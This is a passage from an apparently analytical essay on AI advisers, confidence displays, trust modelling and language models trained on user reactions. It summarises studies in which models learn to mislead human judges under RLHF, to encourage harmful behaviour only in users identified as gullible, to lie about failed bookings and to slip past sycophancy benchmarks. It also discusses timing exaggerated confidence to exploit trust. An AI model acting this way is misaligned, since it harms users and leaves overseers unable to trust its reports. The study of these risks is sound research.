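| 80% | 26%, 74% | 5.2, 4.4 | 70%, 46% | 7.2, 8.0 |

Without help, only about a quarter of the participants noticed that the AI's confidence was miscalibrated, and most thought it was about right. Trust did not differ significantly between the three groups, but participants who saw inflated confidence figures followed wrong advice more often, and those who saw understated figures rejected right advice more often. Both groups gained less from the AI than the group that saw calibrated figures.

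This result differs from that of the experiment on paintings, where exaggeration helped, probably because the advice on paintings was better. People working alone were right on about 65% of these photographs and the AI on 70%, so the AI had little advantage. If their errors were independent, the AI was right in about five of every nine cases where exactly one of them was right. On the paintings, the advice was right in about five out of six disagreements.

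Telling people about the miscalibration made most of them aware of it, but their decisions didn't improve significantly. Participants trusted the AI's predictions less, although its accuracy hadn't changed. Those with the overconfident adviser went from adopting too much advice to adopting less than the calibrated group. They over-relied less and under-relied more, and their accuracy stayed about the same. Participants who learned that their adviser was underconfident had good reason to follow it more, but their adoption rose by only about four points, which was not significant. Li, Yang and colleagues suggest that people may judge an AI as they would a colleague, and take overconfidence for arrogance and underconfidence for lack of skill. The wording of the notices may also have contributed, because they illustrated each fault with a 20-point gap between confidence and accuracy, twice the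 real one.

The practice feedback alone would hardly have revealed the exaggeration. An average confidence of 80% implies eight right answers out of ten, and the AI gave seven. A user keeping count would need about 64 cases before an accuracy of 70% fell two standard errors below the displayed 80%. Few experiments last that long, but a dermatologist who learned the results could see that many cases in a few weeks. Clinicians may therefore notice a modest exaggeration that study participants miss.

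A reader who gets feedback is more likely to keep trusting an honest correction than a dishonest one. The reader with a slope of 0.6, described earlier, takes a displayed 91% to mean 80%. If the advice is right 80% of the time, this reader expects four mistakes in twenty cases and sees about four. If the system instead displays 99.3% for advice that is right 55% of the time, the reader expects one mistake in twenty and sees nine. The reader would suspect the honest display only after comparing the figure itself with the record, or after being told that it is inflated. The second experiment suggests that such a warning would reduce trust in the adviser somewhat, even though the display had led the reader to the correct estimate.

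### A model that keeps track of trust

If people's reactions depend on their past experience, a system needs some record of that experience to predict them. *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2023) treats trust as a hidden state. Nobody can observe it directly, but it affects whether the person accepts the next recommendation, and it can change after each outcome. In this hidden Markov model, the next state depends only on the current state and new information.

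The model has three parts. The first gives the probability that a new user starts in each state, based on the first task and on the person's age, gender, education and familiarity with AI and programming. The second gives the probability of moving from one state to another. The third gives the probability of accepting the recommendation in each state. The second and third parts both use the current task, the size of the penalty for a wrong decision and the outcome of the previous task. There are four outcomes, since the person may have accepted or rejected advice that was right or wrong.

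To fit the model, Li, Lu and Yin had 245 people judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant made 20 decisions with an AI that was right on 15 of them, and learned the result after each one. Participants gained 10 points for a right decision and lost either 5 or 20 for a wrong one, depending on their group. The researchers tried two to six trust states and found that three fitted best. They labelled these low, medium and high according to how readily people accepted advice in each.

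The model predicted individual decisions by people left out of the fitting better than every alternative tested. The alternatives included a neural network with memory and a model in which people weigh the benefits and drawbacks of accepting, much as Bansal and colleagues' rational user does. Removing the previous outcome from either the second or the third part made the predictions clearly worse, and mattered more than removing the details of the current task.

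In the fitted model, someone with high trust who follows the AI is about 15 percentage points more likely to keep that trust if the advice was right than if it was wrong. Right advice slightly raises the chance of moving to a higher trust level, but only for people who rejected it. Trust therefore seems easier to lose than to build, which agrees with the slow recovery in the betting game. Implausibly, people with low trust who follow the AI are 19 percentage points more likely to stay at that level if the advice was right than if it was wrong. This may be an artefact of how rarely such people follow advice.

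A system with this model keeps a running estimate of how much a particular person trusts it and can roughly predict how each outcome will change that trust. The model predicts only the next decision and doesn't choose actions or plan ahead. The experiment didn't display confidence figures. The model needs the outcome of each case, which a clinic may not have for weeks. Researchers have also used models of hidden trust to plan attacks on AI-assisted decisions.

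### Planning past the next decision

A variation on the mole example shows what planning adds. In a long series of moles, the dermatologist judges each one benign and the AI rates each one 70% likely to be malignant. As before, the dermatologist switches a quarter of the time when the screen shows 70% and half the time when it shows 90%, so the final decision is right 40% of the time at 70% and 50% of the time at 90%. In this version, a single AI mistake displayed at 90% makes the dermatologist permanently wary. From then on they switch only 10% of the time, whatever the screen shows, and are right 34% of the time. A mistake displayed at 70% doesn't reduce their trust, because they expect some mistakes at that level.

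A myopic system displays 90% because that gives a 50% chance of a correct decision on the current case, compared with 40% if it displays 70%. Over a hundred cases it gets between 34 and 35 decisions right, since the dermatologist usually becomes wary within the first few. Always displaying 70% gets 40 right. The best plan is to display 70% for the first 97 cases and 90% for the last three, when too few cases remain for lost trust to matter. Planning ahead therefore makes the system more honest for most of the series, but the system also learns when it can safely exaggerate. The selfish partner in Dezfouli and colleagues' trust game followed a similar pattern.

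To find such a plan, the system has to know how much trust a mistake costs and whether it recovers, which a myopic adviser has no use for. Reinforcement learning is a standard way to learn this from experience. For each state $s$ and action $a$, the method called Q-learning estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ by moving it repeatedly towards

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward and $s'$ is the state that follows. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much the future counts. With $\gamma=0$ the system is myopic, and with $\gamma=0.99$ a reward 100 steps away still counts for 37% of an immediate one.

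Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used this method to choose the kind of help a person receives. Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person. On each question the system could show nothing, only an explanation, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed the recommendation on request. The system learned offline, from the logged interactions of 142 people who had received these kinds of help at random, without experimenting on people as it learned.

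The system distinguished 64 states. Each combined one of four question topics with four yes-or-no facts: whether the person enjoyed effortful thinking, whether they had done well on three initial questions, whether they had done well on this topic so far, and whether the AI was right. With four kinds of help, the system had to estimate 256 values from about 3,400 decisions, an average of about 13 per value.

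The researchers trained one policy with $\gamma=0$ to maximize accuracy on the current question and another with $\gamma=0.99$ to maximize learning, which they measured with later questions answered without help. They tested both policies in experiments with 316 and 964 people. In both experiments, the accuracy policy beat the usual practice of always showing a recommendation and an explanation, and one group using it did better than the AI alone. In the first experiment, people who enjoyed effortful thinking were right 75% of the time with this help, compared with 59% unaided and 71% for the AI. People learned more from the learning policy than from the accuracy policy only in the first experiment, and only if they didn't enjoy effortful thinking.

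The accuracy version worked mainly by withholding help when the AI was wrong. It could do this because the experimenters told it which recommendations were wrong, a simplification that Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. In a task with two options, ruling out one answer identifies the other, so the system could have recommended the right one instead. A real adviser would have to rely on its own uncertain confidence, so the gains would probably be smaller.

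The system learned something about how people respond that nobody had written into it. For people who disliked effortful thinking, it often treated the button as equivalent to no help. The logs showed that these people had pressed the button only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for the others. But the system had no estimate of trust, and the version that raised team accuracy didn't plan ahead, which was evidently enough for 15-minute sessions.

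*Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) trains a system that plans further ahead, using recordings of pairs of people playing a cooking game in which they make and deliver soup. In one version of the game, soup counted double if the human partner delivered it. The system learned to put a plate on the counter beside the partner, who then dropped an onion and served the soup. Nobody in the recordings had done this on purpose. Some players had put plates down by mistake and others had picked up nearby plates, and the system combined the two. A system can therefore learn from recorded behaviour ways of influencing people that nobody in the recordings used.

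In a second experiment, soup made only from tomatoes counted double. Only one of the two players in the recorded games knew the details of this rule. The system used the last four moments of play to estimate its partner's current strategy as eight numbers. It learned to block the way to the onions until the partner seemed to be heading for the tomatoes, then do its own work. A version with the same recent history but no separate component for the partner's strategy did worse. All the versions did about equally well with a scripted partner that always fetched onions, which suggests the advantage came from changing what people did.

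With $\gamma=0.99$ and games of 400 steps, this system planned a good part of a game ahead, but it estimated only the partner's present intentions. It kept no record of their character and could not have recognised the same person the next day. Only ten people took part in the tests. Scores rose during each game, which the researchers interpreted as successful influence, though some of the rise could have come from people getting used to the game. Hong and colleagues call influence "a double-edged sword", since a system with the wrong goal can also influence people to do worse.

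### How adaptation rewards a better model

Research on robots offers the clearest comparison between fixed and adaptive models over many encounters. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a self-driving car trying to change lanes. If the car nudges in front of a human driver, the driver brakes. A car programmed to expect this every time does well at first, until the driver learns to speed up and close the gap. An earlier paper, *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022), showed that a common method of this kind lost its effect over repeated encounters, and that robots kept more influence when their actions were harder to anticipate.

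The 2025 method assumes that each of the robot's actions changes both the person's immediate response and their future strategy. The robot starts out unsure how someone will adapt and keeps updating its estimates of what the person is doing now and how that will change. In studies with 11 people and a drone, and 20 people driving a simulated car, it maintained its influence better than existing methods over more than 25 encounters. These are small studies of physical movement, so they provide little evidence of how large the effect would be for advice. Influence here means any change in people's behaviour that helps the robot do better at its own task, whether or not the people benefit.

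This weakens the best evidence that a crude method is enough for advisers, which is how well constant near-certainty worked on the paintings. That advice was wrong 10% of the time, so with feedback participants would have seen about three confident mistakes in 32 questions, and about seven on the sarcasm task. In the betting game, three confident mistakes in a row were enough to lower bets significantly. A system that has to keep persuading the same people therefore does better if it tracks who has noticed its mistakes and how long their trust takes to recover, which is consistent with the theorem linking many-step goals to accurate models. This information is close to what critics mean by a model of credulity, and someone who wanted to mislead the same users for as long as possible would need it too.

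None of these studies built an adviser that tracked a user's trust and planned its displayed confidence over many decisions, so the predicted gain in team accuracy is untested. Designers can avoid much of the need for such a system by displaying calibrated confidence. In Li, Yang and colleagues' second experiment, users kept trusting the calibrated adviser when the researchers told them about its calibration, and it improved their accuracy more than either miscalibrated adviser did. Calibration doesn't remove the incentive entirely, because advice shown at 80% is still wrong one time in five, and people lose some trust after such mistakes too. A system that detected the loss could win the trust back by showing the person its record, or by displaying higher confidence than it had estimated for the next case.

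## Language models trained on people's reactions

Most of the tuned advisers described so far started with no knowledge of people. Vodrahalli and colleagues' response model, for example, had to learn from a few thousand recorded answers how people use advice. A language model has already learned a great deal from human writing, including sales pitches and quarrels. Centaur's ability to predict choices in unfamiliar experiments rests partly on this kind of knowledge. A language model also writes its advice in sentences, so it can change its tone, add detail or leave something out, whereas a display rule can only change a number.

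Both differences affect the argument's second step, which holds that a system must learn to predict people to score well. A language model may be able to predict people before anyone tunes it. It could then have the dual-use competence described in the fifth step even if tuning didn't cause it, so the argument depends on how much training on people's reactions adds to that competence.

### Teaching a model how sure to sound

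*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) describes a training method that is the closest counterpart to adjusting a displayed figure. Language models tend to sound confident whether or not they are right. They may convey confidence through a stated figure, an authoritative tone or invented detail, such as a claim to remember seeing a film at the cinema. The method trains models to express confidence in a way that would lead a listener to accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

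The method uses two language models. The speaker wrote ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions and said how sure it was. The listener then estimated how likely it was to accept each answer. The researchers told the listener to ignore what it knew about the subject. It did this badly, so they also deleted the answer itself from the text, which left the listener little to judge except how sure the speaker sounded. They counted an answer as accepted if the listener's probability was above 0.66, the median in the training data. They then ranked each speaker's answers to the same question:

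1. right and accepted, or wrong and rejected (equally good)
2. right but rejected
3. wrong but accepted

Training made the speaker more likely to produce the better answer in each pair. As in the slider study, a fixed model of the audience predicts the reaction, and the researchers use the correct answer only to score that reaction. But this ranking treats over-reliance as worse than under-reliance, and the trained speakers mostly learned to express more doubt, whereas Vodrahalli and colleagues' rule learned to exaggerate.

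Rewarding right answers might improve a speaker's signals even without a listener, so Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained another version on correctness alone. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, which also served as the listener. The AUROC is the chance that the listener gives a right answer a higher probability than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

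| Speaker | AUROC | Accepted answers that were right | Gave no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.54 | 56% | 0.8% |
| Trained on correctness | 0.58 | 63% | 8.9% |
| Trained on correctness and the listener | 0.74 | 69% | 25.3% |

Across the three base models tested, including one with 70 billion parameters, training with the listener raised AUROC by an average of 13.3 points more than training on correctness alone.

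The researchers then tested the Mistral speaker on people. Five workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk accepted or rejected answers that they thought came from a teammate in a trivia game. After excluding questions whose answers the workers knew, the researchers had 79 answers from the untrained speaker and 78 from the trained one. The workers accepted 32 wrong answers from the untrained speaker and 17 from the trained one. The numbers of right answers they accepted (31 and 30) and rejected (6 and 7) were almost the same. The remaining answers must be wrong ones that they rejected, so team accuracy rose from about 52% to 69%. Five people are too few to say much about the size of the effect, and some of the gain probably came from the trained speaker saying that it didn't know, which nobody can mistakenly accept. Still, the workers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones with the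 trained speaker, and did not simply accept more or fewer answers of both kinds.

The training also affected answers outside trivia. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, an automated judge rated 27% of the untrained speaker's answers truthful, compared with 39% after training on correctness and 55% after training with the listener. The share it rated informative fell from 99% to 90%.

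The trained speaker hedged more when it was wrong and gave more detail when it was right. Asked in which month the attack on Pearl Harbor took place, it claimed 100% confidence and gave "Duh" as part of its reason. It had learned which cues get an answer accepted and used them mainly for right answers. Training with the same listener, but ranking every accepted answer above every rejected one, would teach the speaker to use those cues for all its answers. This would need no answer key. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues didn't try it, but Li and Yin made the same change of target with explanations, and their harmful version also needed less information.

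The listener was an ordinary language model told to act as if it didn't know the subject. It wasn't trained on data from experiments on how people take advice, but training against it still changed what real people accepted. So anyone with a language model already has a rough model of how people respond to advice given in words.

### Training on approval alone

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had an answer key, but developers of language models often have only people's opinions of the output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to imitate their judgements, and the developers train the language model to get high scores from the reward model. The audit problem described earlier should be worst in this setting.

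Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this without instructing the model to deceive anyone. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

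For the passages, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on judgements on the same kind of task and the other on data from a public website where users compare the outputs of two chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark, because evaluators in a pilot study mostly wrote a couple of simple tests. In all three cases, the share of correct outputs barely rose.

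| Reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Judges' errors, before and after | Wrong outputs judged correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements on the same task | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The trained model made more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong.

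These figures may be unreliable. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that much of the result may come from major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and let a model earn reward very easily without doing the task. They corrected the problems in one experiment and found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they argue that the original paper doesn't demonstrate it.

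Even without the bugs, the experiment would be limited evidence about credulity. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which is too long to read properly in three minutes. The judges had to rely heavily on the model's argument, and they were wrong more than 40% of the time before any RLHF. The programming result also fits the distinction between knowing what mistakes people make and knowing when they defer to advice. A model whose code passes simple tests and fails hard ones has learned what programmers forget to check, but it doesn't need to know how they respond to advice.

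Unless raters talk with the model themselves, it also has no information about which rater will judge an output, so it can learn only what works on raters in general. An ordinary user who presses a thumbs-up button, by contrast, has usually just given the model a lot of information about themselves.

### Picking out the users who can be misled

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a model learns from users' ratings. Companies have reason to train on these ratings, since thumbs-up data are free and satisfied users come back. The researchers built four kinds of conversation, with about 128,000 different openings.

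| Conversation | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user is tempted by something harmful, such as gambling | Encourage it |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see this | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | The user is unsure about trying something risky, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | The user raises a political issue and implies an opinion | Agree, however extreme the opinion |

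The starting model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters that already had safety training. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user in the advice conversations, and another copy of Llama did so in the rest. The simulated user rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the bottom-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples. They trained the model to produce more replies like those in the first group and fewer like those in the second, then collected new conversations with the updated model.

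When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. The same happened with Gemma 2, another family of open models, at sizes up to 27 billion parameters. But few real people in a therapy conversation would reward a chatbot for encouraging their addiction, so the researchers also tested those conversations with a mix of users. Some were "gameable", meaning that harmful means could win their positive feedback, and the others were not. Notes that the chatbot had supposedly kept from earlier conversations implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on it, and that the others made their own decisions.

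Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and give the others sensible advice. The effect appeared to weaken little as the share of gameable users fell.

#### Why 2% was enough

A small calculation shows what this result depends on. Suppose a gameable user rates harmful encouragement 9 and sound advice 3, while any other user rates encouragement 1 and sound advice 8. If $q$ is the probability that the current user is gameable, encouragement earns the higher expected rating when

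$$9q+1(1-q)>3q+8(1-q),$$

which means when $q$ is above about 54%. If the model knew only that 2% of users were gameable, encouragement would never pay. It pays only if something about the user raises the probability from 2% to 54%, which takes a cue about 57 times as common among gameable users as among others. The notes in the experiment met this condition easily, because the researchers had them written to mark the two groups.

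Real cues are probably much weaker, but they can add up. If six independent cues are each twice as common among gameable users, the combination of all six is 64 times as common among them. A chatbot that remembers months of conversation with someone could plausibly collect that many cues, but an adviser that sees one slider position could not.

Williams and colleagues tried weaker cues, with half of the users gameable. In one version, they removed the notes and made the two groups' opening messages hard to tell apart. The model struggled to distinguish the groups in one-turn conversations but had no trouble in two-turn ones. In another version, the openings were identical, so only users' replies could reveal their group. The model then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

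That would be a poor guide to a population in which gameable users are rare. With 1,000 users, 20 of them gameable, the same error rates would lead the model to encourage 15 gameable users and 196 others, which would lower its total score under the ratings above. The researchers expect the error rates to change with the proportion of gameable users. A model trained on a population with few of them would probably need more evidence before risking a harmful reply.

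The version with favourite colours gives the clearest evidence on whether the model gained new knowledge. The notes linked gameable users with red, for example through a lucky armband, and the other users with blue. The model learned to treat the two groups differently, and did so faster than when the notes described gullibility. Williams and colleagues think describing someone as gullible may have made the safety-trained model more careful with them at first. Nothing in human writing suggests that people who like red are easily led, so the model can only have learned this from feedback.

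#### How far the behaviour carried over

No opening appeared twice, so the model could not just memorize which reply suited which user. What it learned also carried over to other topics within the same kind of conversation, and sometimes to other kinds. A model trained only on the advice conversations also lied consistently about failed bookings. Reading a simulated user's wish for approval thus helped it even when the bad news was quite different. This is a limited test of transfer, because the simulated user was of the same kind each time.

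Standard benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (the tendency to tell people what they want to hear) mostly missed the change. Training often left the scores unchanged even when every user was gameable, and when only 2% of users in the therapy conversations were gameable, the trained model's scores no longer differed from the original model's. Misleading only certain users helped the model pass these tests, because the test questions contained none of the cues that triggered the behaviour.

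The researchers also tried to prevent the behaviour. Mixing in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, had little effect. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking conversations, it stopped the model from lying about success, but the model instead learned to win users' approval by nudging them away from booking, which the filter often failed to recognise as harmful.

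### What simulated users can and can't show

No real person took part in the experiment. Williams and colleagues explain that repeatedly deploying such models and collecting people's ratings would be very costly and might be unethical. They claim only that harmful behaviour can emerge in plausible settings, not that it is common. They also acknowledge that some features were artificial. For example, the booking tool always failed, and users who took the risky action in the advice conversations always had a good experience afterwards.

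For the question of credulity, the choice of simulator matters more than these details. In three of the four settings, a copy of the starting model played the user. The trained model may therefore have learned which replies get approval from Llama when it plays a gullible person, and these might differ from the replies that gullible people approve of. The listener in *LACIE* was also a language model, but Stengel-Eskin and colleagues checked the results on humans, though only five.

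Real users who are gameable on one subject may also not be gameable on another. The simulator made them consistent by design, and the earlier evidence on whether credulity is a single trait was mixed. A person who wants to hear that another drink is fine may react badly to flattery about politics. Learning that a user is gameable would then help a model less than it did in the experiment, and the model would have to learn which users are gameable on which subjects.

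Williams and colleagues cited Wen and colleagues' study as evidence from people that made their own results more credible. Chandna and colleagues' review has since weakened that support. Carroll is an author of both the review and Williams and colleagues' simulated-user study. Larger experiments on manipulation by language models have used real people, but they have mostly tested something else. Akbulut and colleagues left personalized techniques aimed at vulnerable groups to future work.

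### What current models do without such training

Akbulut and colleagues changed Gemini 3 Pro's behaviour only through its instructions, and the model learned nothing from participants' reactions between conversations. Its effects therefore show what a recent model can do with its existing abilities.

They measured propensity by having another language model look for eight manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in the conversations about public policy. The techniques appeared in 30.3% of responses when the instructions called for them and in 8.8% when the instructions did not. They measured efficacy by comparison with the control group that read information cards.

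On public policy, the model was more effective than the cards on most measures, and the instruction to manipulate made no significant difference. On finance, where the model had its largest effects, the instruction led more people to strengthen a view they already held but had no significant effect on the other measures. On health, people who talked with the model without the instruction were less likely to strengthen their view than people who read the cards. The health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they were written as focus group reviews, so part of the difference between topics may be due to the cards and not the model.

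People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to where it attacked an outside group or gave them reasons to doubt the world around them. These correlations are weak and not corrected for multiple tests, and the model may have appealed to fear or guilt when participants were already resisting. If the correlations hold up, the model used manipulative techniques without reliably choosing the ones that work.

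Results also differed between at least two of the three countries on every measure in every subject. Of the 24 comparisons between India and either Britain or the United States, 22 were significant, while most comparisons between Britain and the United States were not. Indian participants were more willing to commit to action on health and public policy, although their beliefs strengthened less.

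Akbulut and colleagues also summarize other recent work on persuasion, some of which found that language models can be more persuasive than political consultants and people with a financial incentive to persuade. In large experiments that Hackenburg and other colleagues published in 2025, a model's persuasiveness depended mainly on how much factual information its responses contained. Personalizing the message and using a larger model each had only a small effect. By contrast, Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive. The two groups personalized their messages in different ways, which may explain some of the disagreement.

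### How much the training adds

If a language model can already change people's minds, training it to improve their decisions may add little to what it has already learned about them. The success of *LACIE*'s listener supports this view, because the listener already had knowledge of how confidence comes across. The speed of learning in the simulated-user study supports it too. In most runs, each round of training sampled 160 conversations from each environment and kept ten liked and ten disliked ones. A few such rounds provide very little data for learning how people work, but they may be enough to bring out what a model has already learned. The method also trained the model only on its own replies, with no outside examples of manipulation, so the first manipulative replies had to arise by chance, although later rounds could build on them.

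On this view, the dual-use competence that critics fear was already in the language model before a designer trained it for team accuracy. Someone with bad intentions could elicit it more easily by writing instructions, the method Akbulut and colleagues used.

The opposing argument is that knowing many ways to influence people is different from knowing when each will work. When told to use manipulative techniques, Gemini used them more than three times as often but usually changed no more minds. Feedback from people could teach a model when each technique works. The favourite-colour experiment shows that training can teach a model something about an audience that it could not have known beforehand, and the version with identical openings shows that a model can learn to draw out such information during a conversation. Both used simulated people, but the way of learning doesn't depend on that.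 If some group of real users tends to reward being misled and the model can recognise its members, their ratings will reveal that tendency.

This kind of knowledge also best fits the word credulity. General persuasive skill, such as presenting many facts, works on careful people too, and often should. Knowing who will accept a claim they shouldn't, and on which subjects, is mainly useful to someone who wants them to accept it or someone trying to protect them. A helpful adviser could use it to add a warning for the users who need one.

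Such knowledge may be more useful than the small effect of personalization in the 2025 experiments suggests, because those experiments measured how many minds a message changed. In Williams and colleagues' study, targeting also helped the model avoid bad ratings from the other 98% of users and go unnoticed in the benchmarks. Similarly, a fraudster who contacts only likely victims may persuade no more of them than one who contacts everybody, but fewer people will report the fraud.

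An experiment could distinguish between the two views. Researchers would take a language model before and after training for team accuracy, instruct both versions with equal care to mislead people, and test them on new participants. If the original version got people to accept 30% of its wrong answers and the trained version 32%, the training would have added little that a manipulator could use. If the trained version reached 45%, the result would support the critics. Repeating the test on an unrelated task would show whether the difference was general.

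None of the studies in this section made that comparison. Wen and colleagues and Williams and colleagues compared models before and after training, but didn't instruct either version to mislead. A model that misled more people after training may therefore have learned how to do so, or may only have become more willing to use an ability it already had. Akbulut and colleagues did give such instructions, but only to one model, which had not been trained on its participants' reactions. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues isolated the listener's effect, but trained and tested only for a helpful goal.

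## Keeping the model inside the interface

When developers train a language model on people's reactions, whatever it learns about them is stored in the same weights that produce its answers. In the slider study, by contrast, everything Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted to people's reactions sat between the AI and the user. They needed to see only the AI's advice and its confidence. Defenders of tuned advisers can cite this design to argue that if knowledge of people stays in the interface layer, the AI behind it never acquires the competence that critics fear.

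### The parts of the arrangement

The predictor produces an answer and a confidence, and nothing users do afterwards changes it. The response model, two networks with about 600 weights each, predicts how a person will react to a displayed confidence. Vodrahalli and colleagues used it to fit the display rule but left it out of the system that gives advice, so they could include age, sex and education among its inputs even though a real product might not have that information. The display rule has two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and is the only part fitted to people that runs when someone asks for advice. The records of what participants saw and did are not part of the product, but all the information about people in the other parts comes from them.

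Someone who stole the predictor would get an ordinary classifier. If its developers trained it on correct answers, it contains nothing about how people take advice. The slider study was a partial exception because its "AI" was an average of earlier participants' answers. Anyone who had that average could look up which paintings most people misjudge, but not when people give way to advice.

A later training run is a bigger risk to the predictor than theft. Laboratory results can arrive late or never, so a hospital's engineers may use the dermatologist's final verdict as the label when they train the next version. But that verdict depends partly on the AI's advice. Suppose the dermatologist first judges a hundred moles benign and the AI calls them all malignant. With the switching rates used earlier, the records will contain 25 "malignant" verdicts if the screen showed 70%, and 50 if it showed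 90%. A classifier trained on those verdicts will rate the same moles as more dangerous if the earlier display was more persuasive. Its engineers will have unintentionally taught it something about when dermatologists defer to the AI.

The response model is the part most worth stealing. A thief could use it to find which figure is most likely to move a 60-year-old who is 70% sure of the opposite answer. A new owner could keep it and change the target, since the correct answer enters only when the display rule is fitted. It could also serve as a simulated user in a later training run. Vodrahalli and colleagues chose networks that let a computer trace how a small change in the display changes the final answer. Someone with access to the predictor's weights could extend that calculation to the predictor and adjust it too. The separation between interface and AI therefore depends on a choice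 that an engineer can reverse.

The display rule reveals very little. Its two numbers, written to three significant figures, allow about a million combinations, enough to store one yes-or-no fact about each of 20 people. A thief would learn that people like the participants underuse weak advice, which was already known. Many different populations would produce the same two numbers, so a later training run couldn't recover the response model from them. A new owner could mislead people by passing false estimates through the rule, but they could also do so without it by always displaying near-certainty.

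The slider study's records are public, so anyone can fit a new response model to them for free. Collecting the records cost about $600, or less than eight cents a response.

### What the constraints cost

Each part of the arrangement limits what the system can learn or do, which could reduce team accuracy. The table lists six of these limits. Nobody has switched them on and off one at a time in a single experiment, so the estimates of lost accuracy come from different sources.

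| Constraint | What it prevents | Cost in team accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Few parameters | Storing different tactics for different cases | None detectable on the paintings; unmeasured elsewhere |
| No change of the recommended answer | Showing "malignant" for moles rated harmless | None in simple cases; unmeasured otherwise |
| No record of individual users | Profiles of who is easily moved | Unmeasured; probably small in short sessions |
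| One-step objective | Building up trust in order to exploit it later | About 6 decisions in 100 in the invented mole series, if the system exaggerates |
| No training signal to the predictor | Knowledge of people spreading into the AI itself | 1.8 points in Amin and colleagues' simulation |
| Deleting the response model and its data | Reuse for another target | None at first; grows as users change |

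The evidence on parameters comes from the test on paintings, where a single constant did about as well as the two-number rule. Vodrahalli and colleagues also refitted the rule in simulation for advice that was 75% and 85% accurate. The curves were similar, which they take as a sign that the rule can tolerate small changes in the advice's accuracy.

A small rule could lose more accuracy where one system serves very different tasks. Suppose that when the person and the AI disagree, the AI is right 84% of the time on one task and 40% on another, and that a bolder display raises switching from 25% to 50% on both, whether or not the advice is right. For every hundred disagreements on each task, the bolder display leads to 17 more correct decisions on the first and 5 fewer on the second. Adding a number or two to the rule for each task would avoid the loss on the second task without recording much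 about any individual.

#### When the answer stays the same

Forbidding the system to change the recommended answer doesn't reduce team accuracy if the system's confidence is calibrated and it has no access to the person's first answer, because the recommended answer is already the more likely one. The constraint also prevents the clinic owner's simplest trick, showing "malignant, 90%" for moles that the AI rates almost certainly harmless.

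It gives less protection when a decision depends on a probability far from 50%. Suppose the dermatologist who orders a biopsy whenever the chance of malignancy is at least 5% believes the figure on the screen. If the AI puts a mole's chance of malignancy at 10%, an honest display shows "benign, 90%" and the dermatologist orders a biopsy. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=1$, the rule shows "benign, 96%". The chance of malignancy now looks like 4%, so the dermatologist doesn't order a biopsy, even though the recommended answer is the same. An insurer that wanted fewer biopsies could raise $\beta$.

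A rule fitted with good intentions could make the same mistake if its designers counted both kinds of error equally. Vodrahalli and colleagues note that where a mistake is very harmful, a designer could fit the two numbers with a loss function that reflects the harm. That would help with this dermatologist, but the designer would need to know how much worse a missed melanoma is than a needless biopsy, and users may disagree about that.

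#### Individual users and long series

Refusing to keep individual records could, in principle, make decisions much less accurate. In the earlier example, some users followed only very confident advice and others dismissed it as boasting, so no single confidence figure worked for both. If the two groups are the same size, the advice is right 80% of the time, and users alone are right 65% of the time, then a personalized display would get 80% of decisions right and a uniform one 72.5%. Real differences are probably much smaller, because personal information added little in the studies of choice and of political messages.

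The disadvantage of keeping no records should grow with repeated use, because the system will show someone the same figure even after they have just seen it make a confident mistake. Vodrahalli and colleagues assumed that each person stayed the same throughout, and they list this as a limitation.

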